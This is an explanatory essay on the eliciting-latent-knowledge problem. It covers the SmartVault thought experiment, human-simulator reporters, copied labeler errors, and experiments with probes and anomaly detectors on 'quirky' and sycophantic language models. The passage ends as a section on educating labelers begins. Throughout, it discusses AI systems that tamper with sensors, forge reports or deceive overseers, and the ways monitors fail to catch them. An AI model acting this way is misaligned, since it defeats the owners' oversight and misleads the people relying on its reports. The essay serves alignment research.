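# Reporters that simulate idealized or better-informed humans

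## A predictor, a reporter and labelers who see only the camera

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model that predicts the world well may contain information its developers cannot see, and the problem is to get truthful answers about that information from the model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The obvious method is to attach a question-answering component, called a reporter, to the model and train it on answers that humans supply. But a reporter can get a perfect training score by predicting what a human would say, regardless of what information the model contains. The simulated human could be a typical member of the group that supplied the answers, one particular member with that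 person's bad habits, or somebody with more time, more scientific knowledge or better help than any of them had. A reporter that simulates such an improved human is right more often than one that simulates an ordinary human, which makes it more useful but also harder to distinguish from a truthful reporter.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from theft. It is full of sensors and machinery far too intricate for the owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's predictor takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. Humans judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A planner then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video should be judged good.

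The design is attractive because the owner can judge the result without having to follow the actions. This is also its weakness, because an action sequence that keeps the diamond on its pedestal can produce the same forecast video as one that swaps it for a fake or feeds the camera a picture of a diamond. Christiano's earlier *My research methodology* describes almost the same machine and gives a reason to expect the search to favor tampering: a staged scene can look better than any future the system could really bring about.

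An owner might add cameras that watch each other, or send somebody in to look. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are sensible but refuse to rely on them. A capable enough system could fool all the sensors at once, and in the worst case it could incapacitate the visitor and forge the visitor's report. They also dislike that the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect a diamond from the system that guards it.

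They would rather ask the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the screen will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, then something in its computation presumably represents the theft, or the trick that keeps the picture unchanged. This is loosely what they mean when they write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Latent knowledge is information that the predictor uses to make the forecast but that the forecast does not display. The reporter is a second output attached to the same network. It shares all the computation that works out what is happening, and uses the result to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

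### Two reporters with the same score

What the reporter might learn depends on the predictor's internal structure, so Christiano and colleagues assume a simple one. The predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. A variable may be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on one wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the earlier video and the actions at their known values, computes the joint distribution of everything else, and uses the part that covers the later video. If tampering is the reason the diamond will stay on screen, the tampering has to appear in that distribution.

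The human labelers, whose answers train the reporter, have their own Bayes net with different variables. They see the video from before the actions, the log of actions and the predicted video from after them. From these they infer probabilities for their own variables, and they answer each question using the variables it concerns.

Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's finished picture of the situation into the labelers' terms. Suppose the labelers have one variable for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the three values covers that location and sets the labelers' variable accordingly, without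 using what the camera shows.

The human simulator infers the same variable using only the predictor's observations, including the predicted video. It runs the labelers' own inference on them and reports the result. For example, suppose the labelers think there is a 1% chance that a robber has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera, and that a hacked camera gives a clean picture half the time, whereas a safe diamond always does. After a clean picture, their probability of a hack is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.99), or about 0.5%. The human simulator therefore answers with more than 99% confidence that the diamond is there. It would give the same answer even if the predictor's own variables implied that theft was nearly certain.

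Christiano had put the contrast into symbols before the SmartVault existed, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let S be the histories a human can conceive of, P the human's probabilities over them, and O(s) what the human expects to observe if history s is the true one. The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′, and a map c carries its histories over to human ones. For a question q and observations ω, the two policies are:

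- HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))
- IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Both end in human concepts, but they differ in whose model is used for the inference. HumanAnswer does not use c, and Christiano worried that c might be so complicated that training would settle on the formula without it. Suppose that in one world a cat really is in the room, and in another a hacked camera shows a video of a cat. The map c distinguishes the two worlds, but HumanAnswer gives "there is a cat" for both because the observations are the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same comparison with the diamond. In two worlds with identical video, the human simulator answers "Yes" both times, while the direct translator answers "Yes" and then "No".

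One might expect training to sort this out. Labelers cannot supply reliable answers about attacks they do not understand, so the baseline method keeps to cases they do understand. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is obvious, and the labelers answer only where they are confident. The hope is that a reporter which answers these easy questions correctly will go on to answer hard ones honestly. On the easy cases, though, what a labeler would conclude and what is true coincide. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers throughout the training set and get the same loss, the score that training tries to minimize. (If the labelers make mistakes, things get worse, since the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores better.)

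The outcome therefore depends on which reporter training finds, and people's intuitions differ about which one that will be. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expect some strategy to yield the honest policy. This is plausible because the predictor already represents what is happening, so putting that into words looks like the short way to an answer. But a predictor whose task involves people also already contains machinery for predicting them. A reporter could reuse that machinery, while translation might have to be learned from scratch.

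Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalized this tie as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the grader need not be human. Suppose the grader never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it, and the training method does not favor any agent that performs optimally in training over another. Then the method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Their example is a model that labels code as correct or incorrect. If an engineer's labels are right on every training snippet, the model can do equally well in training by learning whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two answers differ when someone submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to catch.

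The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Friedl and colleagues prove only that the bad outcome may happen, because correct feedback alone cannot break the tie. This result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, so it doesn't cover methods that inspect the model's internals or favor one kind of agent for some other reason. They also assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, which removes the translation step that makes the SmartVault problem hard.

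### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues do their research as a game between two roles, which one person can play alone.

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case: how the predictor works inside, and how the humans reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead.
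5. The builder may reply that the case is incoherent, or that training would not produce the bad reporter after all.

If the reply succeeds, the breaker needs a new case, and if it fails, the builder needs a new method. The SmartVault argument so far is one round. The builder proposes training on easy questions, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the labelers use different Bayes nets, the builder hopes to get the direct translator, the breaker points out that training could produce the human simulator instead, and the builder has no good reply.

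The standard is the worst case, so one coherent story of failure is enough to reject a method, however unlikely the story. Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* that the task may be impossible, putting the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%. Part of the argument for working this way is that thinking up one failure on paper takes far less time than finding out how a method behaves in practice. Another part is that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after they can, with little warning. The drawback is that a counterexample shows only that a method can produce a human simulator, not whether it would do so one time in two or one time in a million.

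Critics have objected that a large neural network is not a tidy Bayes net, and nobody thinks it is. Christiano and colleagues reply that inference of this kind is a plausible part of what a capable predictor does, and that it would be odd if an honest reporter became impossible just because the predictor reasoned simply. Anyone proposing a method that needs the predictor to be messy therefore has to explain how the mess helps. This argument seems right for ruling methods out, but it is much weaker as a guide to what present systems do. There are also limits on what the breaker can invent. Christiano once imagined a predictor that simulates the world atom by atom, then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer it was running on. He had to drop that story, though a version in which the predictor merely has an unfamiliar model of the world survived.

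A counterexample also has to be a clear case of a wrong answer given against better knowledge. Christiano and colleagues apply three tests:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question meant to clarify the words.
- **The answer is plainly wrong.** A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a clear case. Someone who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not.
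- **The model knows the answer is wrong.** Typically it predicts the visible effects of an event correctly while denying that the event took place.

The last test depends on what counts as knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues admit they have not formally defined. Their working criterion is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and that this tracking improves the model's predictions. A predictor that forecasts a diamond on screen only because the screen has always shown one would not meet this criterion, so its reporter's wrong answer would reflect ignorance. They also set aside silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it answers "banana", because they expect ordinary training techniques to eliminate them.

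None of this requires the labelers to understand how the diamond was stolen. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, Cotra explained that the thief may use technology no human could understand within the training budget. Humans must still be able to understand the outcome, that the diamond is no longer in the room.

The budget matters because Christiano and colleagues also require a method to be competitive. It may use only a little more computation than training the same predictor without any safeguard, and the finished model must run about as fast and do its original task about as well. Without this condition, the builder could propose educating the labelers for as long as it takes. They impose it because somebody will build dishonest systems if honest ones cost far more. One can dispute that reasoning, and a developer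 or government willing to pay ten times as much would have more options, but several of the counterexamples to better-informed labelers depend on the competitiveness condition.

No one has won the game yet. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. ARC answered the main families of proposals with counterexamples. Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, is now looking for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks produce their behavior, according to *Returning to ARC*.

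### A thousand thefts

An invented example lets us compare simulators by counting. The SmartVault might carry out any of 1,000 plans, all of which end with the diamond gone while the camera still shows it. The predictor's internal state registers the theft every time. The plans differ in what a human would need in order to notice the theft. For each plan, the question is "Is the diamond still in the room?"

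| Group | Plans | What it takes to notice the theft | Plain human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | A look at the action log, which gives the attack away at once | "No" | "No" |
| B | 300 | Ideas the labelers have but would not think of | "Yes" | "No" |
| C | 200 | Science that humans with assistance could learn | "Yes" | "No" |
| D | 100 | Facts that only the predictor has captured | "Yes" | "No" |

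The plain human simulator misses 600 of the 1,000 thefts. Labelers can confidently add only cases like group A to a training set, and the two reporters agree on those cases. The group sizes are arbitrary, and 60% is not the chance of losing the diamond. If the owner rejects every plan that gets a "No", the planner can still choose from 600 thefts, and it needs only one that looks better on video than actually guarding the diamond does.

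Five other simulators are more specific than the plain one, or better informed:

- **One particular labeler:** the reporter gives the answers of a single person with known faults, and repeats that person's mistakes.
- **A human who thinks for longer:** the reporter applies the labelers' existing ideas to the same observations, with more patience than they had.
- **A human who has learned more science:** the reporter reasons from the observations with concepts the labelers lacked.
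- **A human helped by AI:** the reporter predicts the verdict someone would reach with AI assistants, for instance after a debate between them.
- **An ideal evaluator:** the reporter answers as a perfect judge supposedly would, an idea close to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which trains a language model under varying qualities of oversight so that developers can ask for the "ideal" one in deployment.

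## A reporter that copies one labeler's mistakes

Suppose one person labels all the training data for the SmartVault's reporter and never reads the part of the action log that covers the ventilation system. Whenever a theft goes through a vent, the labeler confidently writes that the diamond is safe. If 40 of the 400 thefts in group A use the vents, a reporter that reproduces this person's answers misses those 40 as well as the 600 that the plain human simulator misses. It is a worse reporter than the plain simulator, but it gets a better training score than both the simulator and the direct translator because only it reproduces the labeler's mistakes about vent thefts.

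*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) made this argument before the SmartVault example. It imagines an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person, User1, places objects on the pedestal, and another, User2, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each label is the last step in a causal chain: a farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 looks at it, decides what it is, and presses the button. The trainers want the label to refer to the strawberry, but they can only indicate the strawberry through User2's judgment and her button press.

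Concepts from late in the chain fit the labels better than concepts from early in it. "Whatever makes User2 press the button" covers both real strawberries and plastic fakes that fool her. Yudkowsky adds a case in which User2 slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. Facts about strawberries can't explain that label, but a model that includes the peel on the control room floor can predict it. Yudkowsky concludes that, in the limit of advanced intelligence, the best classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2".

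The obvious countermeasures have problems. If the AI makes a plastic strawberry to test whether it counts, User2 presses the button and the experiment supports the wrong concept. If the trainers forbid the AI to use its model of User2, its concept of a strawberry may become so complex that it includes her psychology anyway. The problem may also appear late, since an AI could learn to understand strawberries during development and people only afterwards. Yudkowsky did not think these problems were hopeless. One suggestion was to let the AI learn the strawberry concept well and then allow it no further complexity.

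### What a copied mistake is worth

Copying a labeler's mistakes does not always help a reporter of limited size trained on limited data. The reporter has to contain some description of each mistake it copies, so whether copying helps depends on how many labels the mistake affects.

Suppose a labeler gets 1,000 of a million labels wrong because of the same habit, and every reporter answers with 99% confidence. The usual training loss for each label is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the reporter gave to that label. A truthful reporter gives each wrong label a probability of 1%, for a loss of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. A reporter that copies the habit gives the same label 99%, for a loss of about 0.01 bits. The two reporters have the same loss on the 999,000 correct labels, so the copying reporter's total loss is lower by 1,000 × log₂ 99, or about 6,630 bits.

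Suppose training selects the reporter with the smallest sum of loss and description length, both in bits, a rule that real training follows only loosely. If the two reporters are otherwise equally long, training selects the copying reporter whenever the labeler's faults take fewer than 6,630 bits to describe, or about 830 characters of plain text. "Ignores the ventilation log" takes 27 characters, or 216 bits, but a reporter would have to express this fault in the variables it works with, which could take many more bits.

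The saving rises with confidence, from 3,170 bits at 90% to 9,960 bits at 99.9%. It also grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the description of the habit stays the same length. With ten million labels and the same error rate, copying saves 66,300 bits. Collecting more labels from the same person therefore makes the problem worse.

If the labeler instead hits the wrong key at random, 1,000 times in a million, a reporter can reproduce the slips only by storing a list of where they happened. The list takes about 11,400 bits, which is more than it would save, and doesn't help predict the next slip. The truthful reporter is still penalized for the slips, but so is every rival. Whether an error is random depends on what the reporter has access to, so the scarf on the pedestal is a random error only for a model that cannot detect the banana peel.

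People's errors on hard tasks are mostly ones a model can learn to copy. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) traces them to failures of reasoning and social biases, and warns that the traditional remedies may therefore not work well. How many of these errors a model copies is an empirical question. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoids some of the weaker model's errors but not all. The paper's example of an error the strong model copies is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, because learning this simple rule greatly reduces the loss.

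### Cleaning up the labels

Christiano and colleagues answer Yudkowsky in an appendix on data errors. They agree that learning the direct translator in some sense requires "zero systematic error", but disagree with him about how hard that is to achieve. They propose several fixes.

The mildest fix changes the loss. If training rewards an exact match with what a human would say, every arbitrary preference over wording or degree of confidence gives the human simulator an advantage. Instead, the trainers could generate an alternative to each answer and penalize the reporter only when a human finds its answer unambiguously worse. Honest answers should hardly ever be penalized. But forecasts would rarely be penalized either, even poor ones. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a probability of 10% was not clearly wrong, and a human may hesitate to rank it below one that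 said 90%. Christiano and colleagues expect to get around this by having the reporter answer questions about many sampled outcomes, so that probabilities can be calculated by counting. The fix doesn't help with the ventilation log, because that labeler is sure of a wrong answer.

Christiano and colleagues would train an AI critic to catch the labeler's confident mistakes. The critic raises ways in which the labeler might be mistaken, and the labeler withdraws the label if a caveat seems serious. Frequent withdrawals do no harm, provided that enough confident labels remain. They think the critic's job is fairly easy for an AI that can already predict the outcome, the truth and the human's judgment. They acknowledge a weakness in a footnote: a sophisticated enough critic might be able to make a person doubt anything. Groundless doubt removes labels without adding false ones, so it is less dangerous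 than groundless certainty. But a critic that raised doubts selectively could still skew which cases remain in the training set, and the hope of preventing this depends on keeping the critics honest.

With that kind of help, Christiano and colleagues think labelers could reach an error rate of one in a billion on the cases where they are confident. At that rate, a billion labels would contain about one mistake, worth less than seven bits. They call this level of confidence unextraordinary but cite no measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone would verify such a rate without a better judge to check the labels against. Consistent labels can still be wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes five annotators whose labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct on the test set, on a task where language models far outperform people. The SmartVault's labelers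 would have easier questions, since they can skip the ones that puzzle them, but they wouldn't be puzzled by cases that fall in their blind spots. Having several people label the same case would expose a fault that only one of them has, but not a fault they share.

Extreme care on every label would also be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the labels that matter most. If a handful of examples determine whether training produces the truthful reporter or the human simulator, those examples should have an unusually large effect on how the reporter answers where the two disagree. Influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example were missing, could identify them for relabeling or removal. This looks promising for rare, isolated mistakes. A thousand instances of the same mistake are harder to find this way, because removing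 any one of them changes very little while the other 999 remain.

Training the reporter on less data would also reduce the advantage of copying the labeler's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues note that if 10,000 labels were enough to train the truthful reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. Even at one in a thousand, 10,000 labels would contain ten mistakes, and copying them would save only 66 bits, about eight characters of text. But it is unclear how to train the reporter with so few labels. Letting it reuse the predictor's parameters would speed up learning, but could speed up learning the human simulator most. Christiano and colleagues also worry most about cases where translation is complicated relative to the predictor, and learning it in those cases probably takes a lot of data.

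A more drastic option is to do without human labels, which leaves no human errors to copy. On the task where annotators reached 60%, the label-free method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. The method draws out concepts already prominent in the model. It failed when the experimenters defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, because that had nothing to do with the model's idea of a good poem. For the method to produce a truthful reporter, truth would have to be more prominent in the model than what people would say. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which some other feature is more prominent than truthfulness and tested a range of standard methods on them, including training on easy questions.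 None performed reliably well, and combining them helped only partly.

### Perfect labels leave a tie

If all the repairs succeed and the labeler starts reading the ventilation log, the copying reporter loses its advantage and the vault's owner learns of 40 more thefts. But the plain human simulator and the direct translator still fit the data equally well, and only the inductive bias of training, meaning its tendency to prefer some equally good fits over others, can break the tie.

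This is the main reason Christiano and colleagues put data errors second. If training favors the human simulator even on perfect data, better labels cannot help. If it favors the truthful reporter, it can tolerate some errors in the labels. By the earlier arithmetic, an advantage of 1,000 bits would outweigh about 150 confident mistakes at 6.63 bits each. They also suggest that by the "best possible" classifier Yudkowsky may have meant the most natural one, or the one that would do best on further data, rather than the one with the lowest training loss. On either reading, inductive bias is still what needs to be studied.

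Their order of work seems right, because nobody can say how accurate the labels must be before knowing the size of the margin. But Yudkowsky's worry remains, because a labeler error rate of one in a thousand requires a margin of 6,630 bits per million labels, and no one has shown that any training method provides one.

### Alice and Bob

Yudkowsky had proposed that a toy model of the problem should include labelers who make systematic mistakes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built something close to this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They assembled 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with the correct answers and a second set of answers that followed a plausible but faulty rule. Under the faulty rule for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the answer is "yes" if the city lies east of Greenwich. Under the one for addition, a sum counts as correct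 only if its first digit is one too high. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each set separately, which produced 96 models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and by the faulty rule when the name was "Bob". The models had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

The reporter is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations at one layer and gives a score for "true". Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name and correct labels, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's name. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts scored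 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the first score to the second. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

So models trained to give a wrong answer mostly still represented the correct one, and a probe could find it. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues point out that the training labels are consistent with both, since the correct answer and the model's answer are the same in Alice's contexts. Two methods that search for the truth without labels seldom followed the output, but they were less accurate, each recovering 54% of the gap.

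This experiment is easier than the case of the ventilation log because the probes behind these figures had only correct labels. Only the language model was trained on Bob's mistakes. The results therefore show what a reporter with correct labels can recover from a model that copies a person's mistakes, but they are little evidence about a reporter whose own labels are faulty. Mallen and colleagues did train some probes on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts and then move them to Alice's, where the language model switches to correct answers. As one would fear, the probes did not switch with it. The language models had also learned from Alice's correct answers to ordinary human questions, so no probe had to translate from unfamiliar concepts.

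Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's contexts without deciding what the right answer was. They recorded normal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it, with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detector was picking up an unfamiliar name. They replaced the two names with 16 of each kind, trained the detector on four of the Alice-like names and tested it on names not used in training. Detection improved on only one dataset and often got much worse. Across a wide range of detectors, anomalies in arithmetic remained fairly easy to detect, but on questions about city populations the average AUROC was 0.91 for one language model and 0.49 for another. The more capable model was harder to monitor, though two models are too few to establish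 a trend.

Sycophancy is a more natural case of a model adopting one person's mistake, and probes do badly on it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a language model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had stated a preferred answer. They collected the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on these cases. They did similarly badly when the user expected falsehoods, a test designed to separate what is true from what the user expects. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well everywhere, so the model contained a general signal of truth that the narrower training had missed. Training that probe required labeled examples of sycophancy.

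*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tests a simple case of this problem. A language model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards it for telling the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit is also the answer the task calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to track either one. The two are opposites in conversations with rivals, where this probe scored 0.006 on a model that always deceived rivals, so its predictions were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it had about twice as many examples, and it may only have recovered a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.

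Honest conversations did not always produce a backwards probe, and there was no way to tell from those conversations alone whether a probe was backwards. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. The remedy that worked in Jayabahu's game was to add correct labels for cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differ. For the SmartVault, those cases would be thefts in which the labeler believes the diamond is safe.

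## A reporter that simulates a human who thinks for longer

Christiano and colleagues describe a training method in which the person who stages a theft also labels it, because that person knows what happened even when observers are fooled. For part of the training data, a trusted human operates the SmartVault by hand and tries to fool other humans who are watching, for instance by hacking the camera and removing the diamond. The operator, rather than the observers, then labels whether the diamond is still in the room.

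These questions, unlike the easy ones, distinguish the plain human simulator from the direct translator. When the operator has fooled the observers, the simulator answers "Yes", but the translator answers "No", which matches the operator's label.

### A hundred vulnerabilities

The operator doesn't have to be cleverer than the observers or know more science. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that all the humans share one model of the world. If people knew different things, the researchers would collect labels from many operators and let "the human model" stand for some combination of what they all know. The operator has an advantage because they look around for an idea and then choose actions to carry it out, whereas an observer has to guess the idea from the actions.

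Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and bases the plan on number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign in the log that anyone exploited them, and concludes that the camera is working properly. If everybody thought of three vulnerabilities at random, an observer would consider the one the operator used only 3% of the time.

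Thinking of the right vulnerability can greatly change how likely a hack seems. Suppose the humans think there is a 1% chance that somebody has hacked the camera, divided equally among the 100 vulnerabilities, and that the video would look normal either way. Suppose also that an attack through vulnerability 9 always leaves a certain pattern in the log, which otherwise appears in one log in 100,000. Someone who thinks of vulnerability 9 and finds the pattern should compare a probability of 0.0001 for such an attack with about 0.00001 for a coincidence, and be about 91% sure of a hack. The observer, who has the same log and the same beliefs about cameras but has only ruled out three other vulnerabilities, still thinks the chance of a hack is just under 1%.

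The operator's labels are unusually reliable on the matters the plan was about, but not on everything else in the building. Sometimes an operator will find an attack that the predictor misses, and then the direct translator gives a wrong answer and loses points too.

### The same ideas, searched more thoroughly

The method fails because the operator's plan consists entirely of human ideas. If the operator explained the attack through vulnerability 9, an observer could follow every step. A reporter could simulate an observer who patiently looks for signs of all 100 vulnerabilities and recognizes the attack at number 9. The reporter would then match the operator's label using only the video, the log and the human model.

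With only 100 vulnerabilities, such a reporter would need little more than a checklist. If each attack exploited one of them at random, all 100 would appear in the training data after about 520 attacks on average. But Christiano and colleagues note that the number of ideas an operator might use is generally exponentially large. Even with 100 vulnerabilities, an attacker can choose from 161,700 combinations of three, and about 10³⁰ combinations of any size. A checklist can't cover that many, so the reporter needs a general method of inferring causes from observations.

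Perfect inference would give the exact joint probabilities of all the variables in the human model, given the video and the log, but it is infeasible. Generating a possible world from a Bayes net is easy. One starts with the variables that no arrow points to, draws a value for each, and continues along the arrows. Working back from an observation to its causes can be far harder, because it means finding the best explanations among an enormous number of candidates.

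Encryption is an extreme case. Suppose the operator writes a message and encrypts it with a 128-bit key, and the question is what the message says. The observers know what encryption is and would understand the answer, but a computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

The counterexample works even if the reporter's inference is imperfect, as long as the reporter makes the best inference it can with the available computation and does as well as the direct translator on the training data. The encrypted message does not put this reporter at a disadvantage, because a predictor that cannot decrypt the message does not represent its contents, so the direct translator cannot report them. If the message shows up later in the video, both reporters have access to it.

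Christiano and colleagues conclude that no training case favors the direct translator over this best-effort reporter. The argument takes the possibilities in turn:

1. The operator leaves the diamond alone. Both reporters answer "Yes", which is correct.
2. The operator steals the diamond and the predictor's state registers the attack. The direct translator answers "No". Since the attack uses an idea available to humans, the best-effort reporter can find it too, and it also answers "No".
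3. The operator steals the diamond and the predictor's state does not register the attack. The direct translator has no theft to report, so it answers "Yes". The best-effort reporter also misses the attack and gives the same wrong answer.
4. An attack that relies on concepts humans lack would separate the two reporters, but no human operator can plan one, so the training data does not contain any.

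The second step is the most open to dispute. Christiano and colleagues reason that a predictor that correctly forecasts a normal-looking video despite the hack must have identified the vulnerability, and that a reporter doing its best within the human model would then identify it too. They acknowledge that this skips some subtleties. The predictor might use its own concepts to quickly find an attack that would take far too long to find by searching through human ideas. Such cases would favor the direct translator, which reuses the predictor's work. Training might also penalize the simulator for its long search.

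Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that somebody could build a dataset of such cases, though they have no good method for doing so. In practice, they would still have highly skilled people devise situations that are as hard as possible for a simulator but easy for anyone who knows what really happened.

The third step is also less certain than it looks, but this uncertainty helps the simulator. A reporter that searched human ideas more thoroughly than the predictor did could find an attack that the predictor missed. It would then match the operator's label where the direct translator did not, and training would favor it. The simulator would gain this advantage by being right, unlike the reporter in section 2's example, which gained a similar one by copying a labeler's mistakes.

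The training method still fails, because the breaker can choose a situation in which the training attacks are easy enough to infer. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set out the contest rules, required proposers either to offer a new method that could handle all the troublesome features of the earlier counterexamples at once, or to argue that some of those features were impossible or inconsistent with one another. A defender of the human-operator method could try the second option by arguing that best-effort inference must sometimes fall behind the predictor, even on attacks that humans can devise.

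### A fact about transistors

The two reporters can give different answers once the AI operates the vault. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a human. The attack works by a physical principle that is missing from the human model. The predictor uses this principle to forecast what the camera will show, so its state represents the tampering and the direct translator reports it. The best-effort reporter can check every vulnerability a human could think of and still miss this one.

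We can calculate what extra thinking would achieve from a numerical example in one of their appendices. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. The log shows the vault repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which humans can notice but see no significance in. Humans assign a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber and a 1% chance to it tampering with the sensors to make everything look normal. The predictor's model includes that repeated access can corrupt neighboring memory, as a first step toward corrupting the camera, and it assigns a 49% chance to tampering.

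Suppose the video then shows the diamond in its place. Ignoring the small chance that it did both, the vault either stopped the robber or tampered with the sensors. In the human model these are equally likely, so the probability that the diamond is safe is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. In the predictor's model tampering is 49 times as likely, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. The 50% is already the exact result of inference in the human model, so thinking longer about the same observations would not change it.

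An answer of 50% might at least alarm the owner. But if the humans trusted the vault more, the same reasoning would produce a confident mistake. If they thought it stopped 90% of robbers and tampered with the sensors in 0.1% of cases, a perfectly thorough human would be 99.9% sure that the diamond was safe. Rowhammer is a real fault of this kind in memory chips. Somebody who had learned about it could catch the attack, but only by adding a new concept to the human model.

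### The surprised operator

The operator's labels might help even here. In training, the operator who supplied the label always knew about the attack because they had planned it. A reporter that learned to answer as the person who chose the actions would might therefore reveal the AI's attacks too.

Christiano and colleagues explain in a footnote why this may not work. The reporter would be simulating a human operator, and a human who lacked the concept would probably have found the transistor attack by luck. That operator would not know that the actions had corrupted the memory. They would be as surprised as the observer to learn that the diamond was gone, and until then they would answer "Yes".

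If the attack required 40 particular yes-or-no choices, a human choosing at random would get them all right about once in a trillion attempts, so it would be much more likely that someone else was at the controls. Christiano and colleagues concede that, under realistic uncertainty about the situation, a lucky operator is not really the most likely explanation. They still think it very plausible that the reporter would generalize to that explanation, because nothing in its training involved an event so improbable.

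A reporter that did look for the best explanation could arrive at something worse. In their example, somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI now makes the decisions. A reporter that had learned to predict the operator's label would presumably give whatever answer that AI would enter.

Human tests would not expose the best-effort reporter. If the owner hired a new team to attack the vault and compared the reporter's answers with what the team had done, the reporter would err only on attacks that were also too hard for it to infer. A direct translator would make the same errors, by the argument about training cases. The new team could stage attacks that no earlier operator had thought of, but not deliberately stage the transistor attack.

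Of the 1,000 thefts, this reporter can also catch the 300 in group B, which can be detected using only ideas the labelers already have. If its search succeeds every time, the number of undetected thefts falls from 600 to 300. The owner gains less than the halving suggests, because the planner needs only one undetected theft that looks better on video than the best honest plan. Suppose each theft independently has a 1% chance of looking better. The chance that at least one does is 99.8% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰) with 600 undetected thefts and still 95% with 300.

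## A reporter that simulates a human who has learned more science

People who lack the concept of memory corruption can't find the transistor attack by thinking for longer, but they can learn new concepts. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider educating the humans who operate the vault and label the results. Individuals learn about the world by reading, studying and working through arguments, while humanity as a whole also learns through observations, hypotheses and experiments. Christiano and colleagues call all of this "doing science", including everyday learning that wouldn't usually be called science.

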